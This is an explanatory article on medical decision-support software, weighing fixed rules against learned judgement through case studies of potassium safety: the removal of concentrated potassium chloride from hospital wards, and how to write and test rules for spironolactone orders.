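# Fixed safety rules and learned judgement in medical AI: which treatment actions should be blocked by rule

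## What fixed rules and learned judgement are in medicine

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings or advice about a particular patient, usually while they are ordering a drug or test. Hospitals have used it since the 1970s. Much of it consists of rulesets, which are conditions that people write down and that always give the same output for the same input. Newer systems rely on learned judgement, in which a model trained on patient records or text produces the decision and nobody has written out the criteria. These systems include language models, the technology behind chatbots, which developers now use to review prescriptions and, in some projects, to adjust treatment.

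A ruleset or a trained model can stop a dangerous action, but either can also stop a treatment that the patient needs. Potassium, a mineral in the blood that keeps the heartbeat regular, is a good test case because too much or too little can kill.

### The path of a drug order

When a hospital patient's blood potassium is low, a doctor may decide to give potassium chloride through a drip. The order passes through prescribing, transcribing, dispensing and administration, and something can go wrong at each stage. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, defines a medication error as any error "of commission or omission" along this path, so failing to give a drug that the patient needs is also an error.

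Software can first step in when the doctor picks a drug from a menu. MITRE's *Types of CDS Hooks*, a guide from a US non-profit research organisation, describes how a hospital's record system can call outside software at this point to check for clashes with the patient's other drugs. The doctor may not have entered a dose yet, so a dose check has to wait. HL7's *Order Sign*, from the body that sets standards for exchanging health data, covers the later point when the doctor is ready to sign. The record system then sends the outside software the draft order, which now includes the dose, quantity and route, along with identifiers for the patient and the person ordering. The listed fields don't include laboratory results, so software checking potassium has to fetch the latest level separately. Either a ruleset or a language model could run these checks through the same connection.

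After the doctor signs the order, a pharmacist checks it for drug interactions and allergies before releasing the drug, according to *Patient Safety Primer*, an older edition of the PSNet text. In a hospital, a nurse usually gives the drug. For these last stages, ASHRM's *Medication Safety Tip Sheet* (2025), from a US society of healthcare risk managers, recommends automated dispensing cabinets, barcode systems and "smart" infusion pumps. The barcode scan compares the patient's wristband with the label on the bag, and the pump compares the programmed rate with limits the hospital has loaded into it. These checks are also fixed rules, and they are narrow. A pump limit can catch a drip set to run ten times too fast, but it doesn't help decide whether this patient should have potassium at all.

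Two hours later, the laboratory may report a high potassium level while the drip is still running. A check that runs only when the doctor signs the order will miss this, so hospitals also write rules that run when a new result arrives.

### The parts of a rule

In June 1989 researchers met at Columbia University's Arden Homestead to find out whether hospitals could share their rules. They settled on a common format, the Arden Syntax, in which each rule is a short text file. *The arden syntax for medical logic modules* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993) includes a sample rule about co-trimoxazole, the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The drug can reduce the number of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection.

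The sample rule's *trigger* is the arrival of a new neutrophil count in the hospital's database. Its *data* are the last two counts from the past week and whether the patient has an order for co-trimoxazole. Its *condition* is that the patient is taking the drug, the latest count is below 1,000 per cubic millimetre, and the count is falling. Its *action* is a message warning that the drug may be making the neutrophil shortage worse.

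Because the rule is written out, a reader can work out which cases it misses. It gives no warning for a patient whose count was 400 on Monday and 400 again on Thursday, because the count has not fallen. It also gives no warning for a patient with only one count that week, because there is nothing to compare it with. And if a doctor starts co-trimoxazole the day after a low count comes back, no warning can appear until the laboratory stores another count.

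Digoxin, a heart drug, can cause dangerous rhythms in a patient whose potassium is low. According to LIMSWiki's *Arden syntax*, Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York watched for this combination with three rules. One ran when a digoxin order came in, one when a potassium result came in, and one when the laboratory reported a digoxin level. Without the potassium trigger, the potassium of a patient already on digoxin could fall dangerously low without any rule running. A dangerous situation that no rule in the set detects is called a coverage gap.

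Rules also need exceptions, and the sample rule has none. Pryor and Hripcsak explain the need with potassium. A doctor who finds that the last blood sample was haemolysed, meaning that red cells burst and released their potassium into it, looks for the previous result. The same doctor ignores a value that is four years old and treats a reading of 56.6 mmol/L as a laboratory error, probably a misplaced decimal point, because no living patient has such a level. A rule that runs unattended handles these cases only if its author anticipated each one. A working version of "digoxin is risky when potassium is low" therefore has to specify how old a result may be, which values are plausible and what to do about a spoiled sample. It also has to specify whether the order goes through or waits for a blood test when the patient has no potassium result. That choice is a clinical decision, which the rule's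 author makes in advance for every such patient.

Each Arden file has a slot for the name of the specialist who validates the rule locally. Pryor and Hripcsak want that slot left blank whenever a rule moves to another hospital, so that someone there has to take responsibility for it. Names and database structures also differ between hospitals, and a rule that worked in Utah can fail in New York because of a mislabelled laboratory test. The borrowing hospital must therefore rewrite the queries that pull data from its own records.

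Wright, Goldberg and colleagues (2007), in *A Description and Functional Taxonomy of Rule-based Decision Support Content*, counted 181 types of rule in one large healthcare network, with 7,120 instances of use. They sorted the rule types by trigger, input data, intervention and the choices the software then offered the clinician. The choices offered determine how much force a rule has.

### Stops, overrides and escalation

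A soft stop is a warning that the person ordering can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason. Going ahead despite the warning is called an override. A hard stop is a block that the person or system placing the order cannot dismiss, either because the order is impossible or because someone else must approve it. This definition follows *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018). Getting approval might mean calling a pharmacist or a medical specialist, as *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018) describes. Escalation, which means passing a decision from software to a clinician, matters most where software places orders itself, because someone who is awake and has the patient's chart open must then respond to the hard stop.

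A hospital can go further and remove the option from the menu, so the doctor has no warning to dismiss. The review *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies of this kind, and removing the option led to fewer laboratory tests in all three.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, uses "hard-stop" for any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on. Under the definition above, such an alert is a soft stop if it accepts any answer. Anyone comparing success rates for "hard stops" across papers therefore has to check what each paper tested.

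Warnings mostly seem to change what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found better prescribing in 58. Most of the studies tested interruptive alerts, which require a response, and only four tested purely passive ones, which appear on the screen and require none. The evidence is weaker than 58 out of 69 suggests. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with before-and-after or time-series designs, and most of those 56 did not account for seasonal changes. Better prescribing is a reasonable thing to measure, but it does not show that fewer patients die or are injured. Only 10 or 11 studies measured patient outcomes (the abstract and the results give different numbers), and seven of them found an improvement.

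PSNet reports usability tests in which ordering systems with decision support still accepted unsafe orders, and clinicians bypassed the safety steps with little difficulty.

### What a trained model does differently

The Arden group left neural networks out of its standard because it considered them beyond what the conference could handle. They are hard to standardize because they have no list of conditions to write down. Developers give a network many examples and adjust its numerical weights until its outputs match the examples well enough. A model trained on hospital records might estimate the probability that a patient's potassium will be dangerously high by tomorrow. A language model, trained on text, can use the notes as well as the numbers and write an opinion on the order.

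The advantage of learned judgement is that it can use context. Suppose a potassium level comes back at 5.8 mmol/L, and a nurse has noted that the blood was hard to draw, that the patient has dialysis in the morning, and that the previous four results were normal. A good model may take all of this into account even though nobody wrote a rule about difficult blood draws. A ruleset would need a rule for each of these facts and another for how to combine them.

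The model can't guarantee a correct answer for a particular patient. If it was right in 95 of 100 test cases, that is an average, and the doctor has no sure way of telling whether this patient is one it would get wrong. A language model may also give a different answer when the same facts are worded differently. A ruleset guarantees only that the same input will produce the same output, so it can repeat a mistake a thousand times. But a pharmacist who spots the mistake can find the line that caused it and correct it for every later patient, which is much harder to do in a model with a few billion weights.

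Poor data weakens both fixed rules and learned judgement. *Beyond the threshold*, a paper on using evidence at the bedside, describes decision support as written rules or statistical algorithms turning patient data into an output, with the quality of the data limiting the quality of the output. If nobody recorded that a blood sample was haemolysed, a rule cannot test for it and a model can at best infer it from indirect clues. Rules and learned judgement are also combined in practice. For example, a hospital could set a fixed cut-off and block any order whose risk score, calculated by a learned model, exceeds it.

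### Measuring mistakes

The same measures apply to rules and models. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous orders that get a warning. *Specificity* is the share of safe orders that go through without one. *Positive predictive value* is the share of warnings that point to a real danger. Clinicians experience this last measure most directly, because they see the warnings but not the orders that went through without one. It depends on how common the danger is as well as how good the check is, so when a danger is rare, even an accurate check can produce mostly false warnings. Clinicians who see too many false warnings stop paying attention to warnings.

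Lowering the potassium level at which a warning about high potassium appears raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity. The lower specificity matters more for hard stops, because a false hard stop can keep a patient from getting a treatment, while a false soft stop takes a few seconds of the doctor's time and is slightly annoying. All three figures also depend on what the evaluators count as dangerous. If a patient's potassium reached 5.7 mmol/L but caused no harm, evaluators could count the warning as correct or as a false alarm.

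### Why potassium is hard to write rules for

Normal blood potassium is roughly 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L, varying slightly between laboratories. A level below that range is called hypokalaemia, and a level above it is called hyperkalaemia. Cells contain far more potassium, around 140 mmol/L, and the ratio between the concentrations inside and outside largely sets the voltage across the membrane of a resting heart cell. The Nernst equation gives that voltage in millivolts as about 61 times the base-10 logarithm of the outside concentration divided by the inside one. The result is about −94 mV when the outside concentration is 4 mmol/L and about −76 mV when it is 8 mmol/L.

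Those 18 millivolts matter because the channels that start each heartbeat need a strongly negative resting voltage to reset. As potassium rises, fewer channels are ready to open, the electrical impulse spreads more slowly through the heart, and in severe cases the heart quivers without pumping or stops. When potassium is low, the cells take longer to recover after each beat, which allows extra beats and potentially fatal fast rhythms. Digoxin adds to the risk because it competes with potassium for the same pump in the cell membrane.

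The blood potassium level can also change within hours. About 98 per cent of the body's potassium is inside cells, so if 2 per cent of that store leaked out and stayed in the surrounding fluid, the blood level would roughly double. Insulin and some asthma drugs drive potassium into cells in well under an hour. Crushed muscle releases it, and failing kidneys let it build up. In an unstable patient, a morning result may therefore be a poor guide to the level that evening, whereas in a stable outpatient a result from last month can still be useful. Any limit a rule sets on the age of a result will be too strict for some patients and too loose for others. People with long-standing kidney disease also often tolerate a level that would be alarming if it had developed within a few hours.

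Refusing the order may be the riskier choice for the patient with the drip. If potassium has fallen to 2.4 mmol/L and the rule is using yesterday's higher value, a block withholds the treatment that protects the heart. Blocking drugs that raise potassium as a side effect can also withhold needed treatment. Some of them prolong life in heart failure, and co-trimoxazole treats a form of pneumonia that kills people with weakened immune systems. Harm from a refused order is also harder to trace than harm from one that was carried out, because it appears later as worsening disease and may look like bad luck.

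Leaving every case to judgement would not prevent all mistakes, since a model or a tired doctor can allow a dose that stops a patient's heart. Because rules can also be wrong, the choice has to be made separately for each treatment action, based on whether an imperfect rule would be better than imperfect judgement.

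## Taking concentrated potassium chloride off the wards

Hospital wards used to keep potassium chloride in small ampoules of concentrate, which nurses diluted in a bag of fluid before giving it through a drip. The concentrate can stop the heart within seconds if it is injected undiluted. Patient-safety bodies in several countries therefore told hospitals to remove the ampoules from ordinary wards. Few treatment actions have come closer to a total ban. Hospitals can enforce the restriction with hardly any software by keeping the ampoules in a locked cupboard in another part of the building.

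### How the wrong ampoule kills

Nurses routinely draw up clear liquids from small ampoules, such as saline to flush a drip line or sterile water to dissolve a powdered antibiotic. Potassium concentrate came in ampoules that looked much the same. *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert* (Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues, 2005) lists mix-ups with saline, water and furosemide, a diuretic that doctors often prescribe alongside potassium. *Intravenous potassium chloride can be fatal if given inappropriately* (Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, 2003) describes a patient who said the drip site in her hand was getting painful. Someone flushed it with what looked like saline. She stopped breathing within a few minutes, and staff could not revive her.

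*Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* reports that wards at a large Israeli hospital used to stock a 14.9 per cent potassium chloride solution, 10 millilitres of which contain about 20 mmol of potassium. An adult has roughly three litres of plasma, the liquid part of blood, which holds about 12 mmol at a normal level. If the 20 mmol were injected quickly and mixed evenly into the plasma, the level would rise from 4 to more than 10 mmol/L. The heart would receive an even higher concentration, because blood from a vein reaches it before mixing is complete. Given over two hours, most of the same 20 mmol would pass into cells and do no harm.

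Such injections killed five to ten patients a year in the United States, according to the trade report *Keep close tabs on your KCl* (1998). In a voluntary reporting programme, 20 of 23 potassium errors and near-errors involved mistaking the drug for another, and the potassium reached the patient in 16. In one case, a nurse with 22 years' experience took the wrong drug from a cabinet where potassium and a diuretic stood side by side.

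Labels were the earliest remedy. In 1991, after 40 to 50 deaths, the US drug regulator required black caps on every vial of concentrated potassium chloride. But in one of the reported cases, someone had already removed the caps from both the potassium and the saline.

### From advice to a ban

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued its first safety alert in February 1998, on potassium chloride. Its investigators had found the drug involved in more medication errors than any other, and concentrate stocked on the ward had contributed to every potassium case. But the alert was only advice. O'Leary (2003), the Commission's president, conceded in his US Senate testimony, *Patient Safety*, that its inspectors had not specifically measured whether hospitals followed the alerts. The inspectors began checking a short list of safety goals in January 2003. According to the Pennsylvania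 Patient Safety Advisory, the 2004 goals included removing concentrated potassium from patient care units.

Britain moved faster. BBC News reported in 2002 that wrongly given potassium chloride had killed three people within six months in a handful of hospital trusts, the bodies that run National Health Service hospitals. The new National Patient Safety Agency made the drug the subject of its first alert on 23 July 2002. ISMP Canada, a medication-safety institute, quotes the alert's instruction that the concentrate "should be removed from routine stock in wards and clinical departments". Hospitals had until 31 October to do this. In May 2007 the World Health Organization issued *Control of Concentrated Electrolyte Solutions* as one of nine patient-safety solutions. UN News (2007) described the solutions as drawing on measures that had already reduced harm in some countries.

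### The measures in order of strength

Removing the ampoules is the strongest measure because it does not depend on anyone paying attention. In the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High risk medication alert* (2003), the Harvard physician Lucian Leape calls it a forcing function, "a procedure that makes a certain type of error impossible". That is true only where the ampoules are actually gone. To check, Lankshear and colleagues inspected 207 clinical areas in 20 trusts over the three months after the British deadline, searching cupboards, trolleys and opened boxes of saline and water. Five areas held concentrate without permission, and only one was a general medical ward.

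The researchers call this 98 per cent compliance, but 82 of the 207 areas were allowed to keep the drug. Among the other 125, compliance was still 96 per cent, though the trusts had about six weeks' warning of the visit.

Removal works only if wards have a substitute. Factories and hospital pharmacies supply bags of already diluted potassium, so nobody on the ward has to measure or mix it. The *Updated Potassium Chloride Concentrated Injection Alert* from New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission recommends storing these bags apart from plain fluids and considering a limit on the number of strengths, for example by standardising on 30 mmol. A premixed bag is safer than an ampoule but can still kill if it is infused too fast. Some British hospitals bought strong premixed solutions for patients who could not take much fluid, including one with 50 mmol in 50 millilitres, half the concentration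 of the Israeli ampoules. A pharmacist told Lankshear and colleagues that a consultant had recently injected one of the stronger solutions straight into a vein.

Limits on concentration and rate address that danger. They vary between hospitals, but a common set allows up to 40 mmol per litre in ordinary bags and up to 10 mmol an hour on a general ward, or 20 mmol an hour with a heart monitor attached. The prescriber therefore has to state both the concentration and the rate. ISMP Canada advises staff to treat "KCl 40 mEq IV now" as an incomplete order and never to accept the word "bolus", meaning a rapid injection, for intravenous potassium. A computer could easily enforce this by checking that the order includes a dilution and a rate, and that both are within limits.

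An infusion pump can apply the rate limit at the bedside. The nurse selects potassium chloride and the bag's concentration, then enters a rate. The nurse can dismiss the warning above a soft limit, but above a hard limit the pump will not start until the nurse enters a lower rate.

*Who says potassium (KCl) says maximum vigilance* (2021), from the French health authority HAS, describes a trainee nurse who set a 6-gram potassium chloride infusion to run for one hour instead of 24. The supervising nurse was distracted and missed the error. Six grams is about 80 mmol, so the rate was 80 mmol an hour instead of just over 3. A hard limit of 20 mmol an hour would have blocked it. Relias Media's *Joint Commission warns about infusion pumps* describes a fatal American case in which a nurse confused the rate with the total volume, and the patient received 60 mmol in 20 minutes, a rate of 180 mmol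 an hour.

Pump limits come last in the order because they are the easiest to bypass. If a nurse programs the pump in millilitres per hour without selecting a drug, no potassium limit applies, and an injection from a syringe doesn't pass through the pump. The Joint Commission reports that many errors still occur because hospitals and staff do not make full use of the limit software.

### Where the concentrate stays

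Some departments do need the concentrate. In July 2004 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government to ban potassium vials that resembled water for injection. The minister replied that procedures such as heart bypass surgery require the concentrate (Hansard, 2004). Surgeons use potassium to stop the heart while they operate, and the technicians who run the heart-lung machine add more when the patient's potassium level drops.

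The British alert restricted the concentrate to intensive care areas, and required a locked cupboard, a register like the one for controlled drugs such as morphine, and a second practitioner's signature. Staff could not lend it to another department. After a risk assessment, most trusts also allowed it in operating theatres, labour wards or children's wards. Large trusts authorised between 5 and 27 areas to keep it, and Lankshear and colleagues took this range as a sign that some trusts could remove it from more areas.

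Record-keeping was the weaker part of the control. The audit found recording errors, usually a missing second signature, in 20 areas, which is 10 per cent of the areas visited and 23 per cent of the 87 that held any concentrate. One intensive care unit refused to use the register because its nurses already signed twice in the patient's care plan. A risk manager said staff worried about sending a nurse to a cupboard when that nurse was looking after a single critically ill patient.

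### Whether deaths fell

Serious potassium events probably did fall after the Joint Commission's February 1998 alert, though the evidence is thin. In late 1998 a Joint Commission official, Darryl Rich, said in *Glut of medication errors focuses pharmacists on event reporting* that they had fallen substantially since the alert. He gave no figures, and less than a year had passed. Hospitals were reporting more serious events of all kinds, 257 by July 1998 against 171 in the whole of 1997, so a general drop in reporting does not explain the fall. But most of the reports were voluntary, and hospitals may have been reluctant to tell their accreditor about an error it had just warned them about.

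Health Care Logistics' *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!* reports second-hand that the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices described an accidental death from rapidly injected concentrate as the first in 14 years. There were five to ten deaths a year before the ban, so this would be a very large drop even if most deaths went unreported. However, nobody compared hospitals that removed the ampoules with similar hospitals that kept them, and hospitals also adopted premixed bags, barcodes and better pumps over the same decades. Lankshear and colleagues measured compliance, not deaths. Still, the ban very likely caused much of the drop, because nurses cannot pick up an ampoule that is not on the ward.

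### What still goes wrong

The death that ended the 14-year run happened in a hospital that kept its potassium chloride vials only in the pharmacy. During a resuscitation in intensive care, a pharmacist asked for a vial, someone brought it to the room, and a member of staff injected it after a series of misunderstandings. The storage rule had worked until someone made an exception under pressure. Relias Media's *Take steps to improve patient safety or be noncompliant with new standards* describes a less visible workaround, in which emergency nurses mixed potassium themselves without calling the pharmacy.

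Errors also continue where the concentrate is still allowed, and with prediluted potassium. Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, examined 11 years of incidents in Finnish intensive care units and had an expert panel devise further safeguards. HAS's *Accidents related to a high-risk medicinal product* counts ten serious potassium chloride events in one French database and 150 in another, although France had published plenty of guidance. Those totals cover more than ampoule mix-ups, because staff can also give the wrong dose or the wrong rate. Drug Topics' *Potassium chloride mishap* reports on a newborn who died after a tenfold overdose, an error that removing the concentrate from wards does not prevent.

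The ban also moves risk into the pharmacy, where one mistake can reach several patients. On 14 August 2026, staff at Ascension Saint Thomas Midtown hospital in Nashville injected the spines of four joint-replacement patients with potassium phosphate, another concentrated potassium salt, instead of an anaesthetic. Regulators found that three pharmacy technicians had failed to notice the wrong drug and were able to override the checking system, with no pharmacist overseeing them, according to NewsChannel 5's *State investigation into drug mix-up at Nashville hospital pharmacy*. *One week after drug mix-up caused catastrophic complications in 4 patients* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the hospital has since made scanner alerts a hard stop. Regulators had also told the hospital to separate high-alert drugs from the rest, but inspectors who returned in September found them still mixed together, according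 to NewsChannel 5's *Ascension Saint Thomas given reprieve, but investigators find more serious problems*.

### Patients who need potassium quickly

Doctors resisted earlier attempts to remove the ampoules because a potassium level below 2.5 mmol/L can kill and needs urgent correction. They argued that a patient whom an ampoule would have saved could die if the nearest concentrate was in a locked pharmacy at three in the morning.

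A patient with severe hypokalaemia needs diluted potassium at a controlled rate, and a premixed bag on the ward provides that sooner than an ampoule that a nurse must first dilute. Brauer and Rendell-Baker (1990), in *Potassium, Epi Removed to Prevent Accidental Misuse*, reviewed practice at their own hospital after a fatal mix-up. They could not identify any circumstance on the ward or in the operating room that called for concentrate "at a moment's notice", and they withdrew it even from intensive care.

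But their hospital's pharmacy prepared drips around the clock, while none of the 20 British trusts had a pharmacy that stayed open all night. At night, staff at the trusts had to borrow a stronger premixed bag from another ward, try the emergency drug cupboard, and then call the pharmacist on duty. This caused little trouble for most patients, but it was harder for those who could take very little fluid, because an ordinary premixed bag contains too much. One ward sister called the night-time procedure ridiculous. Supply was also a problem at one hospital, which waited three months for its glucose bags.

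Five of the 70 senior managers interviewed wanted someone to monitor whether the restrictions were keeping potassium from patients who needed it. The audit ended three months after the deadline and did not measure delays, so it could easily have missed a rare death from delayed treatment. The risk of delay is a good reason to keep strong premixed bags within reach at night and to leave the concentrate in heart surgery and intensive care units, but it doesn't justify keeping ampoules on general wards, because the known deaths came from having them there.

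### Why the ban needs so little judgement

The ward ban works without any information about the patient. MDLinx's *A catastrophic drug mix-up exposes a medication safety question docs can't ignore* summarises product labelling that requires dilution for everyone, so it makes no difference whether the last potassium result is two hours or two days old, or whether the blood sample was spoiled. Almost nobody on a general ward benefits from an undiluted injection, and a patient who needs potassium can have it as a diluted infusion. Blocking the injection therefore does very little harm, even when the rule's author knows nothing about the case. It is harder to write a rule for tablets that raise potassium as a side effect, because the same tablet can protect the heart in some patients and stop it in others.

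## Drugs that raise potassium: writing the rule and finding its gaps

Spironolactone is a cheap tablet that helps many patients with heart failure live longer, but it can raise their potassium to a dangerous level after a stomach upset or a course of antibiotics. Unlike the ward ban on potassium ampoules, a rule for spironolactone needs blood results, and most of the rule's problems come from those results.

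### How the drugs raise potassium

The kidneys remove most of the potassium that people eat. In the last stretch of each tubule, sodium passes out of the urine through channels in the tubule cells. This leaves the urine with a slight negative charge, which draws potassium from the cells into the urine. Aldosterone, a hormone from the adrenal glands, increases the number of open sodium channels, so the body loses more potassium.

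Spironolactone, eplerenone and finerenone block the receptor through which aldosterone acts. ACE inhibitors such as ramipril reduce the production of angiotensin II, a hormone that stimulates the adrenal glands to release aldosterone. The trimethoprim in co-trimoxazole blocks the sodium channels directly. All these drugs reduce the loss of potassium in urine, so their effects add up. Kidney disease makes the resulting rise in blood potassium larger.

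### Guideline thresholds

The *2021 ESC Guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of acute and chronic heart failure* (McDonagh, Metra and colleagues, 2022) set potassium limits for patients with a reduced ejection fraction, whose hearts pump out a smaller share of their blood than normal with each beat. The table compares spironolactone with sacubitril-valsartan, a combination tablet that often replaces an ACE inhibitor.

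| Potassium (mmol/L) | Spironolactone | Sacubitril-valsartan |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5.0 | Caution before starting; seek specialist advice | Caution before starting; seek specialist advice |
| Above 5.5 | Halve the dose and test closely | Stop and seek specialist advice |
| Above 6.0 | Stop at once and seek specialist advice | Stop (limit already passed) |

Doctors generally also stop an ACE inhibitor when potassium rises above 5.5 mmol/L. They should halve the dose of spironolactone if kidney function, measured by estimated filtration rate, falls below 30 mL/min, and stop the drug below 20. McDonagh and colleagues describe all these limits as expert opinion based on trials and clinical experience, so 5.5 is a convenient threshold for acting rather than the exact point where danger begins.

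Two pieces of advice on sacubitril-valsartan in the same guidance also overlap. One is to halve the dose if potassium stays above 5.5 after the doctor has adjusted the patient's other drugs, and the other is to stop the drug above 5.5. A cardiologist can reconcile them for a particular patient, but a programmer writing a rule has to choose one action for a level of 5.7.

These are the 2021 figures. The European Society of Cardiology issued a new guideline in August 2026, so a hospital writing a rule today has to check each limit against it.

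### The one-line rule

A first attempt might look like this:

```
WHEN a doctor orders spironolactone:
    IF the latest potassium is 5.5 or more:
        BLOCK the order
```

This rule is too loose for a patient about to start the drug, since the guideline urges caution from 5.0. It is too strict for a patient already taking it, since the guideline advises halving the dose between 5.5 and 6.0. If such a patient's potassium is 5.7 and the doctor orders half the dose, the rule blocks the safer order and leaves the full dose on the chart.

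The first change to the rule is therefore to allow dose reductions and set separate limits for new and existing patients. Six hypothetical patients illustrate the rule's other gaps.

### A damaged sample and a fast rise

A patient has taken spironolactone for a year, with potassium around 4.5. Today's result is 6.1, and the rule blocks the repeat prescription even though the laboratory has marked the sample as haemolysed.

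When a sample is damaged, it is safer to treat the patient's potassium level as unknown and take more blood than to add an exception that skips the sample and uses the previous result. The patient's real level may be high too, and nobody can tell exactly how much of the 6.1 came from burst red cells. Delaying a once-daily tablet by a few hours does little harm.

```
IF the laboratory marked the sample as haemolysed:
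    treat potassium as unknown
    REQUEST a new sample today
```

The software now needs the laboratory's haemolysis mark as well as the potassium result. Some laboratories send the mark as a free-text comment, which a rule cannot interpret reliably. Bedside blood analysers usually cannot detect haemolysis, so their falsely high results arrive without a mark.

Another patient is about to start spironolactone. Her or his potassium was 4.4 last Monday and is 5.2 today. The one-line rule allows the order, although the level is above the limit for starting the drug and has risen 0.8 in a week. At the same pace, it would reach 6.0 next Monday.

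The 2021 limits for spironolactone do not cover how fast potassium rises, so the rule's author has to invent a limit for this. Two results from a stable patient can differ by about 0.5 mmol/L through ordinary variation, so a limit much below that would produce many false warnings.

```
IF the patient is new to spironolactone AND potassium is above 5.0:
    SEND the order to a clinician
IF potassium has risen by more than 0.5 within 14 days:
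    SEND the order to a clinician
```

Escalation suits this patient better than a block, because the doctor may know the reason for the rise, such as a potassium supplement the patient has just stopped. The rule now needs two dated results and a reliable record of whether the patient already takes the drug. If the patient has only one result, the rule skips the second check.

### No test for nine months

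The next patient has taken spironolactone for three years and wants a repeat prescription. The latest potassium result is normal at 4.6, but it is nine months old. The one-line rule allows the order because it doesn't limit how old a result can be.

Guidelines suggest different limits on the time between potassium tests. McDonagh and colleagues recommend tests one and four weeks after starting or raising the dose, then at 8 and 12 weeks, at 6, 9 and 12 months, and every four months after that. GPnotebook's *Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists (MRA) in treating heart failure with reduced ejection fraction*, a British reference page for family doctors, recommends monthly tests for three months once the dose is settled, then tests at least every six months and whenever the patient becomes acutely unwell. A nine-month gap is too long on both schedules, while a five-month gap is acceptable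 only on GPnotebook's. If a patient has started vomiting since the last test, the result is out of date even if it is only a few days old.

If a patient has missed a blood test, a short supply avoids the problems of both refusing the prescription and allowing it without a test. Refusing it would take away a useful drug, and allowing it could leave a rise in potassium undetected.

```
IF there is no valid potassium from the past 4 months:
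    REQUEST a test
    new patient: WAIT for the result
    existing patient: ALLOW 14 days' supply, unless acutely unwell
```

Warnings about missing tests do seem to get the tests done. Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, studied these warnings at a primary care clinic in Denver. They bought rules written in Arden Syntax and rewrote parts of them to fit the local laboratory, ordering and pharmacy databases. The rules covered drugs that can cause high or low potassium, kidney damage, liver inflammation or a shortage of platelets. A warning appeared if the relevant result was outside the laboratory's normal range or, for some drugs, if there had been no result for six months. The prescriber could press "Continue" to go ahead, so these were soft stops.

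For 17 weeks from August 2002 the rules ran without showing prescribers the warnings, and for the next 21 weeks prescribers saw them. This let the researchers compare what prescribers did in similar situations with and without a warning, although they did not randomise anyone.

In the second period the rules ran 9,274 times and produced a warning 1,093 times, or 11.8 per cent. Nearly half of these warnings concerned only a missing result. Prescribers ordered the missing test 62 per cent of the time when they saw a warning, compared with 43 per cent when the rules ran silently. Testing did not increase for orders that triggered no warning (17.0 per cent before, 16.2 per cent after), so a general trend towards more testing is unlikely to explain the increase.

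Warnings about abnormal results had a smaller effect, raising the share of orders that prescribers abandoned from 5.6 to 10.9 per cent. Across both kinds of warning, prescribers still went ahead with nearly 92 per cent of orders. That figure probably understates how useful the warnings were, because the ordering system could not record changes to an order, so a doctor who saw a potassium of 5.7 and halved the dose counted as having gone ahead. Steele and colleagues also suspected that their cut-offs were too low. The normal range for potassium ends at about 5.0, well below the level at which the European guideline advises halving the dose of spironolactone.

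It is unclear whether patients were safer during the warning period. One investigator reviewed 163 charts and found definite or probable drug harm in 12 of 116 from the silent period and 2 of 47 from the warning period. The p-value for this difference is 0.23 in the abstract and 0.35 in the results section, so chance could easily explain it in either case.

### A drug from another clinic

The fourth patient takes spironolactone and had a potassium of 4.7 two weeks ago. Another clinic now prescribes co-trimoxazole for an infection. The one-line rule does not run, because the new order is not for spironolactone. Even if it did run, it would find a normal potassium, because the antibiotic has not yet had time to raise it.

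```
WHEN a doctor orders spironolactone OR any drug containing trimethoprim:
    IF the patient takes the other drug, from any clinic:
        WARN: choose another antibiotic, or test potassium within days
```

The words "from any clinic" are hard to put into practice. If the other clinic uses a separate record system, the software needs pharmacy dispensing data or a shared medication list. It also needs a complete list of drug names. Reese, Wright and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving the specificity of drug-drug interaction alerts* that the drug lists behind these warnings often group drugs inconsistently. If a list included co-trimoxazole but not plain trimethoprim, an order for trimethoprim would trigger no warning, and the prescriber would see the same screen as for a safe order.

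Even a carefully written rule will leave some gaps. McDonagh and colleagues also warn about anti-inflammatory painkillers and high-potassium "low-salt" substitutes. Patients can buy both without a prescription, so a hospital database may not record them, but a pharmacist can ask about them. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) acknowledge that the rule checker they use to score language models has a similar limit, because it covers only catalogued contraindications and preset thresholds.

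Even when the warning appears, the doctor may dismiss it, as doctors do with most interaction warnings, perhaps partly because a standard warning contains nothing about the particular patient. Duke and Bolchini (2011) designed warnings that include the patient's own risk factors (*A Successful Model and Visual Design for Creating Context-Aware Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). Duke, Li and Dexter (2012) tested the idea in a six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient physicians (*Adherence to drug–drug interaction alerts in high-risk patients*).

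The trial covered all the drug interactions known to cause hyperkalaemia. One group of physicians saw ordinary warnings, while the other saw the same warnings with the patient's latest levels of potassium and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The researchers counted a patient as high-risk if potassium was above 5.0 or creatinine was at least 1.5 mg/dL.

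For high-risk patients, physicians followed 15.3 per cent of the warnings that included results and 16.8 per cent of the ordinary ones, a difference well within chance. For other patients, the figures were 14.6 and 18.6 per cent, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The lower rate for other patients makes some sense, because a doctor who sees a normal potassium has a reason to go ahead. The finding for high-risk patients is more worrying, because physicians who had the dangerous result in front of them were no more likely to change course than those who got an ordinary warning.

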